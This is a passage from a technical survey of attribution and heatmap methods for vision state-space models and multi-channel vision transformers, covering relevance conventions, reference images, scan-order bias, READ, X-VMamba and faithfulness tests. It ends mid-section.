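Correct rules can disagree too. In the example with a and b, one could give the joint part entirely to whichever factor changes last. If a changes first, the split is 2 and 2, and if b changes first, it is 3 and 1. Both add up to 4. Kakati and Puhan tried such alternatives in VMamba-T and compared the maps with those of the standard rule:

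| Rule | Share of the total | Rank correlation with the standard map |
|---|---|---|
| Three factors split two at a time | 100% | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Joint parts to the last factor to change | 100% | 0.83 to 0.85 |
| Memory decays at the actual run's rate | 100% | 0.94 |
| Memory decays at the reference run's rate | 100% | 0.54 |
| Joint parts dropped from the three-factor product | −1% | 0.15 |

The grouping problem had little effect here, since splitting the three factors two at a time gave nearly the same map. The treatment of memory made a much larger difference. As the last row shows, nothing is left of the total when the joint parts are removed. Nothing about the network determines how to share a joint part, so a large portion of each map depends on a convention.

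### The choice of reference

The counting scan shows why the choice of reference matters. With four 1s as the reference for the sequence 1, 1, 0, 1, the output falls from 4 to 1. Only the third token differs from its reference, so it receives the whole change of −3. With four 0s as the reference, the output rises from 0 to 1. The third token now matches its reference and receives nothing, while the fourth receives the full +1. The third token therefore gets credit for resetting the count only if the reference has a 1 in its place.

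The same thing happens with pixels: a black tyre gets zero relevance when the reference is black, however much the model relies on it. Kakati and Puhan compared maps from several references on 1,000 images:

| Reference | Score difference to explain | Rank correlation with the average-colour map |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 8.9 | 1.00 |
| Black | 8.9 | 0.11 |
| White | 9.0 | 0.22 |
| Strong blur | 8.5 | 0.30 |
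| One noise image | 8.9 | 0.26 |
| Four noise images, maps averaged | 8.9 | 0.39 |

Black, white and average-colour reference images leave almost the same score difference to explain, but the resulting maps have little in common. The γ-rule was switched off for this comparison, which may have made the maps noisier and less alike than they would be with the final method. Even so, anyone reading such a map needs to know which reference image was used.

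### Relevance compared with intervention

Kakati and Puhan tested whether a mechanism's relevance measures its effect on the class score. If it does, a relevance of −2 for selection in some layer would mean that selection lowered the score by 2 there. In one VMamba-T block at a time, they set one mechanism back to its value in the reference run, recomputed the rest of the network and recorded how far the class score fell. If relevance measured the mechanism's effect, relevance and the drop in score should rise and fall together.

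| Mechanism | Noise references | Average colour | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content entering the state | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Content bypassing the state | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Selection | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Memory of earlier tokens | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| Whole scan branch | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

These are rank correlations, and even the best is modest. For selection and memory there is practically no relationship.

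For memory, they also ran the test on the whole network at once, with 250 images. With noise references, memory accounted for 30% of the score difference, so removing its effect should have lowered the class score. Instead, the score rose by 29% of that difference. With a blurred reference, memory's share was 56%, and removing its effect lowered the score by 15%. Across images, share and effect had a correlation of 0.42 to 0.45, so images with a larger memory share tended to show a larger effect. But the average effect did not match memory's share in size or, with noise references, in direction.

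The example with a and b shows how this can happen even when the rules contain no error. Setting a back to 1 lowers the product from 6 to 3, a drop of 3, but the relevance of a is 2.5. Setting b back to 2 lowers the product from 6 to 4, a drop of 2, but the relevance of b is 1.5. The drops add up to 5 and the relevances to 4 because each intervention removes the whole joint part, while relevance splits it between a and b. In VMamba the joint parts are large, and later layers respond to the altered values differently than they did to the values in the original run.

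This limits what one can learn from MambaLIFT's breakdown by mechanism. Content had positive relevance in all 14 blocks, and selection had negative relevance in nine. The interventions do not support inferring from these results that the scan's selection mostly suppresses the predicted class. Selection's relevance pattern also varied more across references than content's did.

Relevance tracked the effects of interventions much better in transformer language models. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) used 100 pairs of sentences that differ only in which of two people gives an object to the other. It replaced internal activations from one sentence with those from its partner and measured the effect on the predicted name. The correlation between LRP-based estimates and the measured effects ranged from 0.55 to 0.99 across eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, it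 was 0.96, compared with 0.01 for estimates based on plain gradients.

The two experiments differ in their interventions as well as their architectures. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues replaced the complete output of a layer, or of one of its parts, with a value from a very similar sentence. Kakati and Puhan replaced individual factors inside a product, often with values from an image of pure noise. When Kakati and Puhan used a reference only slightly different from the photograph and turned off the γ-rule, relevance and intervention agreed to within 0.14%. The mismatch therefore grows with the size of the change, and removing a mechanism or an image region is usually a large change.

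## How scan order and readout position shape the map

Maps of state-space models often give the most relevance to patches that the scan visits just before the readout. The model may really rely more on those patches, a weakness that the map correctly shows, or the method may exaggerate their relevance and make the map misleading.

Corrupting parts of the image can show whether a heatmap's bias toward regions near the readout comes from the model or from the explanation method, which the heatmap alone cannot show. If corrupting a region near the readout changes the output much more than corrupting an equally informative distant region, the bias comes from the model. If the two corruptions have similar effects and the map still favours the near region, the bias comes from the method.

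### How quickly a scan forgets

Each later step multiplies a token's content in the state by the factor A. If A is 0.9, 35% is left after ten steps and about 0.5% after 50. If A is 0.99, 61% is left after 50. On a 14 by 14 grid scanned row by row, the patch directly above another is 14 steps earlier, so when A is 0.9 only 23% of its content is left, compared with 90% for the patch to the left.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) proved in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* that, in a single layer, a token's influence on a later output shrinks at least exponentially with distance. They define influence as the derivative of the output with respect to the token, so the result also covers the token's role in setting its own A and B. The largest decay factor determines the rate, and selection can push it close to 1, so that influence fades slowly. In Mamba models of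 several sizes, the measured influence fell exponentially with distance at initialisation and throughout training, so the models did not simply learn this pattern from their data.

Ali and colleagues found that patches near the class token had more influence in Vim. They averaged the hidden attention between the class token and each patch over the whole test set, for one version with the class token in the middle of the sequence and another with it at one end. ImageNet photographs tend to show the object in the centre, which could explain the result for the middle version, but the pattern moved with the token. They suggest using a class token that has no position in the sequence.

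A patch can be close to the class token in the sequence but far from the centre of the image. Vim's middle class token falls between the right end of the seventh row and the left end of the eighth. If 90% of a patch's content is retained at each step, 90% of the content from the last patch in the seventh row remains at the class token, compared with 43% from the patch in the seventh column of that row. The effect of scan order alone should therefore be strongest at the left and right edges of the image, while a preference for centred objects should favour the middle columns.

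### Corrupting either end of the sequence

Wang, Cai and colleagues also ran the kind of intervention that can separate the two explanations. They trained models on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. Each pixel was a token, the models scanned the 1,024 pixels in one direction, and the class token came last. They then replaced the first or last row of the image (32 pixels) with random noise. H3 in the table below is an older state-space model.

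| Model | Accuracy, clean | First row corrupted | Last row corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.674 | 0.658 | 0.126 |
| RWKV | 0.474 | 0.466 | 0.150 |
| H3 | 0.654 | 0.654 | 0.569 |
| Transformer | 0.580 | 0.447 | 0.535 |

Noise in 3% of the image reduced Mamba's accuracy almost to chance, but only when the noise was next to the readout. A map that is brightest in the last row therefore correctly shows where this model's output is most sensitive. But the last row may not have supplied most of the evidence for the original prediction, because noise can also disrupt the state in ways that ordinary pixels never do. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing a quarter of an image with pixels from a photograph of a horse. The state-space models classified the image as a horse far more often when the replaced part came last.

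Vision models with several scans may behave differently. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) removed a growing share of the pixels along VMamba's scan directions on 5,000 ImageNet images. VMamba lost less accuracy than ViT and Swin. This makes sense because the last patch of one VMamba scan is the first patch of another, and the classifier averages the outputs at all positions. But the experiment compares models with each other, so it is only indirect evidence about whether VMamba favours some positions.

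Another idea is to move the readout and see whether the map changes, but this requires training a new model, which may work differently. Vim was 0.9 percentage points less accurate with the class token at the start than in the middle, and Zhu and colleagues attribute the middle position's advantage partly to ImageNet's centred objects. *LBMamba* (2025) also reports higher accuracy with the class token in the middle (81.0%) than at the start (79.0%), for a modified Vim on 100 ImageNet classes. Averaging all tokens did best in that model, at 82.2%, but did worse than either position in the original Vim. Training data can create position bias too. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) reports that position information helps ViTs only on datasets where the position of image content is informative.

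### Changing the scan order

*Visual Attention Exploration in Vision-Based Mamba Models* (2025) visually examines VMamba's token-to-token matrices, which merge all four scans. To find patterns that don't depend on any one image, it averages each block's matrix over 1,000 test images and plots the patches so that those with similar rows are close together.

In the early stages, patches from the same row or column had similar attention patterns. These groups were less distinct by the last stage, which the study interprets as a shift from position to image content. Blocks within a stage also differed, and some complemented each other. In the third stage, one block attended strongly to the selected patch and its row and column, while two others attended mostly elsewhere. A single block's map can therefore suggest a position preference that other blocks offset.

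The study then retrained VMamba with diagonal, spiral and Morton scan orders, the last of which visits the image in small nested squares. In one second-stage block, every patch attended strongly to the patches before it in the sequence, so the favoured regions changed with the scan order. This block's pattern therefore comes from the scan, not from the image content. Accuracy was about the same with every order, so similarly accurate VMambas can produce differently shaped maps. The study did not alter the images, so it doesn't show how much these patterns affect the class score.

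### X-VMamba

Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *X-VMAMBA*, base their method on controllability, the control-theory term for how far an input can steer a system's state. They first measured each patch's influence on the final state of the scan. The heatmaps were bright in the image corners, where the scans start and end, and Mabrok and Zafari concluded that this was an artifact of the method.

The calculation itself was correct, since the final state does contain mostly the last few patches. But the classifier never receives that state. It receives the average of the outputs at all positions, so the measurement stopped at the wrong place. Their second version, the Jacobian score, adds up a patch's influence on its own output and on every later one:

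score(k) = ‖CₖBₖ‖ + Σⱼ₍ⱼ>ₖ₎ ‖Cⱼ (Aⱼ · … · Aₖ₊₁) Bₖ‖

The earlier three-token scan, with C = 1 throughout, shows the difference:

| Token | Influence on the final state | Jacobian score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 1 + 0.9 + 0.45 = 2.35 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

Token 1 now ranks first because it influences three outputs. This removes the advantage of late tokens, but the score still depends on position. If every A is 0.9 and every B and C is 1, the last patch of a long scan scores 1, while a patch with many others after it scores almost 10. Averaged over VMamba's four scans, the top left corner scores about 5.5 and the centre about 10, so the corners, which were too bright before, are now rather dim. This bias, unlike the earlier one, reflects a real property of the layer, because the last patch in a scan does reach fewer outputs.

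The formula also sums the absolute values of a patch's effects on later outputs, although the classifier averages the signed outputs. A patch that changes one later output by +0.6 and another by −0.6 leaves the average unchanged, but these two effects add 1.2 to its score. The paper's algorithm sums the later effects before taking the absolute value, which gives 0 here, so the formula and the algorithm can produce different maps.

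A faster alternative, the Gramian score, is the sum of

C²B² / (1 − A²)

over the numbers in the state, averaged over channels. It uses only the patch's own A, B and C, as if every later token had the same ones. With B = C = 1, an A of 0.9 gives 5.3 and an A of 0.5 gives 1.3. The score has no built-in preference for any position, but it misses a later token that erases the state. Mabrok and Zafari tested only the Jacobian score.

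For MedMamba, a medical image classifier, first-layer maps of mammograms, skin lesions and blood cells were diffuse. By the third layer, the bright areas lay along the borders of skin lesions, around masses in the breast and on individual cells. Fewer patches had high scores in deeper layers, but the highest scores grew. Changing the scan pattern substantially changed the distribution of scores, but the maps still went from diffuse to concentrated with depth.

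Mabrok and Zafari call the score "faithful by construction" because a high score implies a large influence on the output. Within one layer, with A, B and C held constant, a high score does mean that changing the patch's token can have a large effect on the layer's outputs, but the patch may still have contributed little to the prediction. The score leaves out the token's value, so a token with a value of zero can score highly. The score is also the same for every class, and later layers may cancel the effect. Mabrok and Zafari raise that last objection against other methods, and they list tracing influence through the whole network as future work.

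They ran no deletion test, so their evidence for faithfulness is the theory and the agreement of example maps with what doctors look for. *Norm or Direction?* (2026) also gives a specific reason to doubt that size indicates class evidence in VMamba. It finds that the model's high-norm tokens lie mostly in the background and that information about the class is mainly in the tokens' directions. This finding doesn't refute the Jacobian score, which measures the size of a layer's response rather than the size of its tokens.

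### READ

Trędowicz and colleagues' method, READ, starts from the position that the classifier uses. They built it for VideoMamba, which turns 16 frames into 3,136 patch tokens and places a class token before them. The forward scan visits the class token before any patch, so only the backward scan can carry patch information to it. The backward scan ends with the first frame and then the class token, so the first frame's content has decayed the least at the readout.

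The method has three main steps:

1. **Unroll the scan at the readout.** READ calculates what each token adds to the state at the class token. This uses only one row of the hidden attention matrix.
2. **Project onto a class direction.** Each contribution passes through the output gate and output matrix, and READ measures how far it moves the class token in a direction that raises the chosen class's score.
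3. **Correct for the convolution.** The short convolution before the scan has already blended each token with the three before it, so READ returns part of the credit to those neighbours. Averaged over the small model's blocks, about a third stays with the token itself.

The second step must account for the final normalisation, which discards the length of the class token's vector. If the vector is (3, 4) and the class weights are (1, 0), a contribution of (3, 4) doubles the vector but leaves the normalised score at 0.6, although scoring the contribution directly with the class weights would give 3. Removing the part of the weights that points along the vector leaves (0.64, −0.48), and the contribution's score becomes 0.64 × 3 − 0.48 × 4 = 0. Because a typical block changes the vector by 24% of its length, READ averages the resulting direction over the path from the vector before the block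 to the vector after it.

READ then keeps only the 96 most heavily weighted channels in each block and lowers the scores of patches whose contributions conflict. A patch with contributions of +3 and −2 has a total of 1 and an agreement of 1/5. READ multiplies the total by the square of the agreement, which gives the patch a score of 0.04. This makes the maps sparse, but it nearly erases a patch that raised the model's score overall. To rank frames, READ also divides each frame's average score by the square root of a position term, which measures how much any content at that position could reach the readout.

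### The first frame of a video

Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, ranked the first frame highest in 86.7% of 300 clips from Kinetics-400, a collection of human action videos. MambaLRP did so in 67.0% of clips and READ in 28.0%, compared with 6.2% by chance. READ's rate is lower partly because its frame scores include the position correction.

Trędowicz and colleagues also applied the methods to 40 clips of pure noise. With the model trained on Something-Something, a dataset of clips of people handling objects, MambaLRP's frame scores had a correlation of −0.72 with frame number, so earlier frames tended to score higher. READ's correlation was +0.07, about the same as for random scores. With the Kinetics model, the correlations were −0.51 for MambaLRP and −0.29 for READ.

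The noise test shows that MambaLRP's preference for early frames does not depend on what happens in the video. It cannot show that the preference is a fault of the method, because a model that really gives early frames more weight would do so on noise as well. Comparing the preference with faithfulness gets closer to an answer. Trędowicz and colleagues measured faithfulness as the area under the curve for adding the highest-ranked parts of a clip minus the area for removing them, so higher is better. For time they ranked whole frames, and for space they ranked the patches within each frame. These are the results for the small VideoMamba, including COIN, a set of instructional videos:

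| | Something-Something | Kinetics-400 | COIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| First frame highest, MambaLRP | 35.7% | 67.0% | 12.7% |
| First frame highest, READ | 6.7% | 28.0% | 3.7% |
| Faithfulness in time, MambaLRP | 0.184 | 0.139 | 0.253 |
| Faithfulness in time, READ | 0.154 | 0.144 | 0.298 |
| Faithfulness in space, MambaLRP | 0.451 | 0.536 | 0.564 |
| Faithfulness in space, READ | 0.364 | 0.433 | 0.467 |

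If the preference for the first frame were purely an error, removing it should make the ranking of frames more faithful. That happened on COIN and, barely, on Kinetics-400, except with the smallest model, where MambaLRP did better. On Something-Something, MambaLRP ranked frames more faithfully at all three model sizes. VideoMamba itself therefore probably has some of this preference. Corrupting the first and last frames in turn, as Wang and colleagues did with pixels, would test this directly.

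COIN also marks when each step of a task takes place. READ's top frame fell within the marked step in 53% of clips, compared with 47% for MambaLRP and 44% for a random choice. READ needs no backward pass. A version that processes one block at a time adds 0.06 GB of memory on the largest model, while MambaLRP adds 7 GB.

READ's spatial losses may come partly from treating the output gate as a constant. Trędowicz and colleagues ran one clip through VideoMamba with the gate values from another. The model then predicted the other clip's class in 88% of pairs on Something-Something and 92% on Kinetics-400. Transplanting the scan's step sizes, B and C instead had this effect in at most 2% of pairs. They take this as support for keeping the gate in the calculation. But READ gives no credit to the patches that helped set the gate in earlier blocks, while MambaLRP passes half of the relevance through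 the gate.

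## Which input channels matter: attribution beyond image position

Healthy crops reflect far more infrared light than red light, so a satellite image with both layers helps a model recognise farmland. If a ViT labels such an image "cropland" and its attention map is brightest on one field, the map doesn't show which of the two layers mattered there. The patch embedding has already merged them. For patch n it computes

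tokenₙ = W₁x₁ₙ + W₂x₂ₙ + b + posₙ

Here x₁ₙ and x₂ₙ are the patch's red and infrared pixels, W₁ and W₂ are their learned weights, b is a constant and posₙ is the position vector. Attention weights, rollout and the class-specific maps all score the whole token, so they can't separate the red and infrared terms of the sum. Vim's separate matrix for each embedding channel can't separate them either, because each embedding channel is itself a mixture of red and infrared.

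### Relevance for each pixel and channel

The patch embedding is linear, so layer-wise relevance propagation can divide a token's relevance among all the input values that went into it. This works the same way in a ViT and in Vim. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with eight channels gets 401,408 relevance scores, one for each pixel in each channel.

To draw a heatmap, people usually add up the channels at each pixel, which can hide a conflict between them:

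| | Red | Infrared | Green | Sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | +3 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Pixel 2 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both pixels look equally bright in the heatmap, although infrared counts strongly against the class at the first and has no effect at the second. Summing each channel's relevance over all pixels to rank the channels can hide a conflict in the same way. If infrared has a relevance of +3 on a field and −3 on a road, its total is zero. Reporting each channel's positive and negative relevance separately avoids both problems. The zero for green is also ambiguous, because the model may ignore green or the pixel's green value may be zero, which gets zero relevance under the basic rule.

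The γ-rule can remove a channel's negative contribution before the relevances are summed across channels. If red and infrared contribute +3 and −2 to an embedding channel with a relevance of 1, a very large γ gives them relevances of +1 and 0. Someone who wants to know whether infrared counted against the class should therefore check which rule the method uses in the patch embedding.

### Separate tokens for each channel

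ChannelViT, which Bao and colleagues built for cell and satellite images, cuts each channel into patches separately and makes each patch its own token, rather than merging the channels in the embedding. All channels share the same embedding matrix, and a learned vector added to each token identifies its channel. One class token attends to the tokens from all channels, so any method that scores tokens produces one map per channel.

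Bao and colleagues made such maps for cells treated with chemical compounds, where the model has to identify the gene each compound targets. For a cell labelled KRAS, the relevance was mostly in the Mito channel, which shows mitochondria. For another gene, it was in the channels for RNA and the endoplasmic reticulum. They also took the highest score in each channel, averaged it over 100 cells per gene, and found Mito was the most important channel overall.

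Ranking channels by their highest patch score favours those with a single bright spot. A channel with one patch at 0.9 and zero elsewhere ranks above a channel with 50 patches at 0.1, although the second has the higher total (5 versus 0.9). The maps are examples of where relevance fell. Blanking the Mito channel in KRAS cells would test whether the model needed it there.

Tokens from different channels can also mix from the first layer on, so a Mito token can take in content from the RNA channel, just as a token in an ordinary ViT takes in content from other patches. *ChanSFormer* (Zhang, Sivanandan and Samaras, 2026) splits this mixing into two steps within each layer. Channels first exchange information at the same position, then positions exchange information within the same channel. Each channel has its own class token, and at the end a learned query assigns these class tokens attention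 weights that sum to one.

Each channel's class token exchanges information with the others in every layer, so its final weight also reflects some of their content. This makes those weights unreliable as a ranking of the channels. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that combines the channels only in the final step, so that each weight applies to one channel alone. Keeping the channels separate until then lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 41.6% on the cell images, but only from 64.8% to 63.4% on satellite images with 18 channels.

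Other designs trade off position and channel differently. *ChAda-ViT* (2023) lets tokens attend both within and between channels, for microscope images with up to ten channels. For comparison, it also tests a model that turns each whole channel into one token, so attention can only relate channels to one another and cannot show location. *Isolated Channel Vision Transformers* (2025) trains a model on single channels first and combines them later. It shows an attention map for each of the eight cell channels next to a chart of how strongly the channels' tokens correlate.

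Hyperspectral images have dozens to hundreds of narrow channels, called bands, and some transformers apply attention across them. *SSFT* (Musiat, Ebert and Wasenmüller, 2026) makes one token per band at each location, applies attention among the bands and averages the results, so the attention matrix relates bands directly. However, the model also has a branch for spatial patterns, which begins by mixing all the bands with a convolution. In the paper's ablations, spatial modelling contributed more to accuracy than the band branch did. The band attention therefore describes only part of how the bands influence the prediction, and probably the smaller part.

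In SpectralFormer, each token represents an overlapping group of neighbouring bands. If the groups are bands 1–3, 2–4 and 3–5, band 3 belongs to all three tokens, and a high weight on the middle token could be due to any of its bands. *Transformers Meet Hyperspectral Imaging* (Zhang and Abdulla, 2025), a review of more than 300 papers on hyperspectral transformers, lists limited explainability among the field's persistent obstacles.

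### Learned weights for bands

Some networks learn a weight for each channel. Squeeze-and-excitation, which Hu, Shen and Sun introduced in 2018, averages each channel of a layer over the image, passes the averages through a small network and multiplies each channel by the resulting weight between 0 and 1. These weights usually apply to channels inside the network, which, like embedding channels, don't correspond to individual measured bands. Weights applied to the input instead scale the measured bands directly.

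Pérez-Carrasco, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning for Clouds and Cloud Shadow Segmentation*, did this for MethaneSAT, a satellite that measures methane in 1,080 infrared bands. Clouds and their shadows distort the methane readings, so the network, called SCAN, labels every pixel as cloud, shadow or background. It works as follows:

1. Average each band over the whole scene, which gives 1,080 numbers.
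2. Pass them through a layer about a sixteenth as wide and back to 1,080 outputs.
3. Apply a sigmoid to turn each output into a weight between 0 and 1.
4. Multiply each band by its weight at every pixel, then classify the pixels one by one.

SCAN reached an F1 score of 71.5 on the satellite images, compared with 67.1 for a simpler network that also classifies pixels one by one but has no band weights. On images from the companion aircraft, the scores were 75.0 and 71.3. The band weights probably help, although SCAN's classifier may also differ from the simpler network's in other ways.

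Like attention weights, the gates may not rank the bands correctly by importance, because the classifier multiplies each band again. Halving a gate and doubling the classifier's weight for that band leaves the output unchanged, so a gate has no fixed scale. The gates are also the same for every pixel and class in a scene, so they can't show that one band helped identify a cloud while another helped identify its shadow. A single band can influence every gate through the small network.

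Gates can also balance whole branches of a network. Li and Ye (2025), in *Hyperspectral Image Classification via Transformer-based Spectral-Spatial Attention Decoupling and Adaptive Gating*, compute spatial and spectral attention separately and combine them using a learned scalar weight. A high weight on the spectral branch would suggest that relations between bands mattered, but it would not identify which bands.

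Cross-covariance attention sounds like a direct answer to the channel question. XCiT, a vision transformer that El-Nouby and colleagues published in 2021, multiplies keys and queries the other way round from an ordinary ViT:

- ordinary attention: QKᵀ, one row and column per token
- cross-covariance attention: KᵀQ, one row and column per embedding channel

With 196 patches and heads of width 64, the ordinary attention matrix is 196 by 196, and the cross-covariance matrix is a 64 by 64 matrix whose entries relate embedding channels. If one embedding channel holds red plus infrared and another holds red minus infrared, a large weight between them involves both bands without separating them. Isolating the relevance of red would still require tracing relevance back through the patch embedding.

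Experiments by Bao and colleagues with a related design, the Fully Attentional Network, show that attention between embedding channels does little to keep the input channels separate. The network reached 65.1% accuracy on the cell images, compared with 52.1% for an ordinary ViT, but its average accuracy fell to 1.2% when one of the eight input channels was missing.

### A worked case: scoring protein interfaces

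Docking programs propose many ways two proteins might fit together, and most of the proposals are wrong. *PIsToN* (Stebliankin, Shirali and colleagues, 2023) is a ViT trained to pick out the realistic ones. Its input images are flattened maps of the two facing protein surfaces, and each channel is a physical or chemical property. *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA* (Shirali and Narasimhan, 2025) replaced PIsToN's transformers with Vision Mamba and otherwise kept the design. PUMBA ranked the proposals better than PIsToN on most of the eight test sets.

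Both models divide their inputs into five groups and combine the images with separately calculated energy terms:

| Group | Image channels | Energy terms |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Surface shape, curvature, distance | Van der Waals forces, how deeply the surfaces interlock |
| Exposure | Accessible surface area (RASA), distance | Cost of displacing water |
| Charge | Charge, distance | Electrostatic and related forces |
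| Hydrogen bonds | Bonding potential, distance | Hydrogen and disulfide bonds |
| Hydropathy | Hydropathy (how strongly the surface repels or attracts water), distance | None |

Each feature group has its own network, whose attention map shows regions of the interface. A final network takes one vector from each group and ranks the features by its attention weights, one per group. In PUMBA, the region maps and the feature ranking both come from hidden attention. The region map for the charge group can't separate charge from distance, because the patch embedding merges them. The feature weight for "charge" likewise also covers distance and several energy terms.

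The distance between the surfaces is a channel in all five groups, so the model could rely on distance through the hydropathy network. Hydropathy would then rank as the most important feature.

BioRG, the laboratory behind PIsToN and PUMBA, says PIsToN highlights the features and binding sites most important for its decision. For PUMBA, Shirali and Narasimhan illustrate this kind of explanation with one complex of two identical proteins. Both models gave hydropathy the most attention. The highlighted places on the hydropathy map were mostly water-repelling parts of the protein, and Shirali and Narasimhan take this as confirmation that the model's attention is correct.

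This is weak evidence because interfaces between proteins often contain many water-repelling parts, so the highlighted share has to be compared with the share in the whole interface. The agreement between the two models is also less independent than it seems, since they share inputs, groups and training data. The printed cut-off for highlighting a pixel is a z-score of at least −1.96, which would keep about 97.5% of normally distributed scores and make the map hardly selective. The intended cut-off was presumably +1.96.

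PUMBA's feature weights have two further weaknesses. They are averages of signed hidden attention, so positive and negative values can cancel out. The final scan also visits the groups in an arbitrary order and may favour those next to the class token, so a different order could change the ranking.

In a second example, *Evaluating and Scoring Ebolavirus Protein-protein Docking Models Using PIsToN* (Shirali, Stebliankin et al., 2025) scored ten proposals for how an Ebola virus protein binds to a human one. RASA received the most attention for the best of them. The ranking of features therefore varies between complexes, but neither example tests whether the top feature affected the score. One way to test this would be to replace each group's images and energy terms in turn with average values and record how the score changes.

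### Correlated bands

Neighbouring bands of a hyperspectral image are often almost the same, as Musiat and colleagues note. The training data then hardly determine which of them a model uses. Suppose two bands always have equal values, and both are 1 in this image:

| Class score | Relevance of band 1 | Relevance of band 2 | Total | Drop when band 1 is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
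| x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5x₁ − 3x₂ | 5 | −3 | 2 | 5 |

The three models make the same prediction for every image in which the bands agree. The relevance scores are correct for each model, but they don't show that band 1 holds information that band 2 lacks. Retraining the same network from a different random start could shift relevance from one band to the other. The pair's total relevance is the same in all three models, so it is safer to report relevance for a group of similar bands than for each band separately.

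Near-duplicates cause another problem for attention across bands. Suppose the softmax gives infrared and red weights of 0.67 and 0.33. If the sensor records the same infrared band twice, each infrared band gets 0.4 and red gets 0.2. Infrared's total weight rises from 0.67 to 0.8, even though each infrared band has less weight than before. A ranking of single bands can therefore understate the weight of a part of the spectrum that the sensor samples finely.

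Correlation between pixel values doesn't reveal every redundancy between channels. The satellite data used by Bao and colleagues includes radar channels for the real and imaginary parts of the same signal, which are uncorrelated. ChannelViT still learned very similar identifying vectors for the two parts, which fits Bao and colleagues' view that both provide equivalent information.

### Bands on different scales

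Channels may come in different units, which affects some scores more than others. If one band runs from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 10,000, a change of one unit covers the full range of the first but only a ten-thousandth of the second. Plain gradients measure the effect of a one-unit change, so they can make the second band look unimportant. Multiplying each gradient by the input value removes the effect of the units.

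Shifting a band's zero point changes its contribution to the score. Suppose a band has value 5,000 and weight 0.001, so it contributes 5. Its mean over the dataset is 4,000 and its standard deviation is 500. After standardisation, its value is 2 and the equivalent weight is 0.5, so the band contributes 1 and the remaining 4 goes into a constant. Standardising makes the average image the reference, so a band at its average value contributes nothing.

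Pérez-Carrasco and colleagues standardise each of the 1,080 bands in this way, then rescale each sample by its mean and standard deviation over all bands and pixels. Anyone who wants to test a single band should change it after the rescaling, because an earlier change would also alter all the others.

### Removing a channel or training without it

Removing a channel from a trained model shows how much that model depends on it, while training a new model without the channel shows how much information the other channels can't replace. The two results differed widely in an ImageNet experiment by Bao and colleagues. A ViT trained on colour photographs reached 71.5% accuracy, but only 29.4% when given just the red channel at test time. A ViT trained on red alone reached 70.0%. Green and blue therefore add little information to red, although the first model relied heavily on them.

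Much of that fall comes from giving the model a kind of input it has never seen, which also distorts deletion tests. To reduce this problem, Bao and colleagues trained models on randomly chosen sets of channels. The ViT trained this way reached 68.9% with red alone. The same training made a large difference on the cell images:

| Model | All 8 channels | One channel missing, average |
|---|---|---|
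| ViT | 52.1 | 5.9 |
| ViT, random channel sets | 56.9 | 49.4 |
| ChannelViT | 66.2 | 41.0 |
| ChannelViT, random channel sets | 68.1 | 61.0 |
| ChanSFormer, random channel sets | 73.5 | 65.6 |

Removing a channel lowered the ViT's accuracy by 46 points without this training, but by about 7 or 8 points in all three models with it. The smaller drop is a more believable estimate of what one channel adds.

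The average also obscures large differences in how much each channel matters. For ChanSFormer, Zhang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 10 points across the eight possible removals, which is larger than the average loss of 7.9 points.

Removal and retraining can still disagree after training on random channel sets. The three brightfield channels of the cell images, taken together, show this:

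| Model | All 8 channels | Brightfield removed at test time | Trained without brightfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 56.9 | 45.8 | 55.5 |
| ChannelViT | 68.1 | 57.6 | 56.8 |

Removing the brightfield channels without retraining lowered both models' scores by about 11 points. When the models were retrained without those channels, ChannelViT again scored 11 points lower, but the ViT scored only 1.4 points lower. The channels contain information that the fluorescent stains lack, since ChannelViT used it. The ordinary ViT, which merges all the channels in its first step, gained almost nothing from them yet came to depend on them. A biologist who looked only at the retrained ViT might have decided that brightfield images were not worth collecting.

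These accuracies describe a whole dataset, while a relevance map explains one image. For a closer comparison, one can take a model trained on random channel sets and run it on every combination of a single image's channels. Eight channels have only 256 combinations (the empty set gets a fixed baseline score), so one can calculate each channel's exact Shapley value for the class score. Two channels that the model treats as interchangeable would receive equal credit. With 1,080 bands there are too many combinations to run, so the bands first have to be combined into a few groups.

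## Faithfulness: testing whether a map reflects the model

Poolpol and colleagues require a faithful map to identify all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. But there are several ways to measure influence, so two tests can give different results for the same map without either being wrong.

Most tests remove a set of patches S and record how far the class score f falls:

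Δ(S) = f(x) − f(x without S)

| Test | What it measures | A map does well if |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Δ for growing sets, highest-scored patches first | The class score falls early |
| Insertion | Class score as patches return to an empty image, highest-scored first | The class score rises early |
| SaCo | Δ for each group of pixels alone | Higher-scored groups have larger effects |
| Faithfulness correlation | Δ for random sets | A set's total in the map tracks its effect |
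| Model randomisation | Change in the map when the weights are random | The map changes |
| Stability | Change in the map when the image changes slightly | The map stays the same |

Suppose a class score adds a third patch's signal to the larger of the first two, and the signals are 3, 3 and 1, so the score is 4. Deleting the two strong patches first takes the score from 4 to 4, 1 and 0, an area of 7 under the curve. Deleting the weak patch first takes it from 4 to 3, 3 and 0, an area of 8. The deletion test rewards a smaller area, so it favours a map that ranks the strong patches first. But removing either strong patch alone leaves the score unchanged, while removing the weak one alone lowers it by 1, so a test that removes each patch separately favours a map that ranks the weak patch first.

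### What fills the gap

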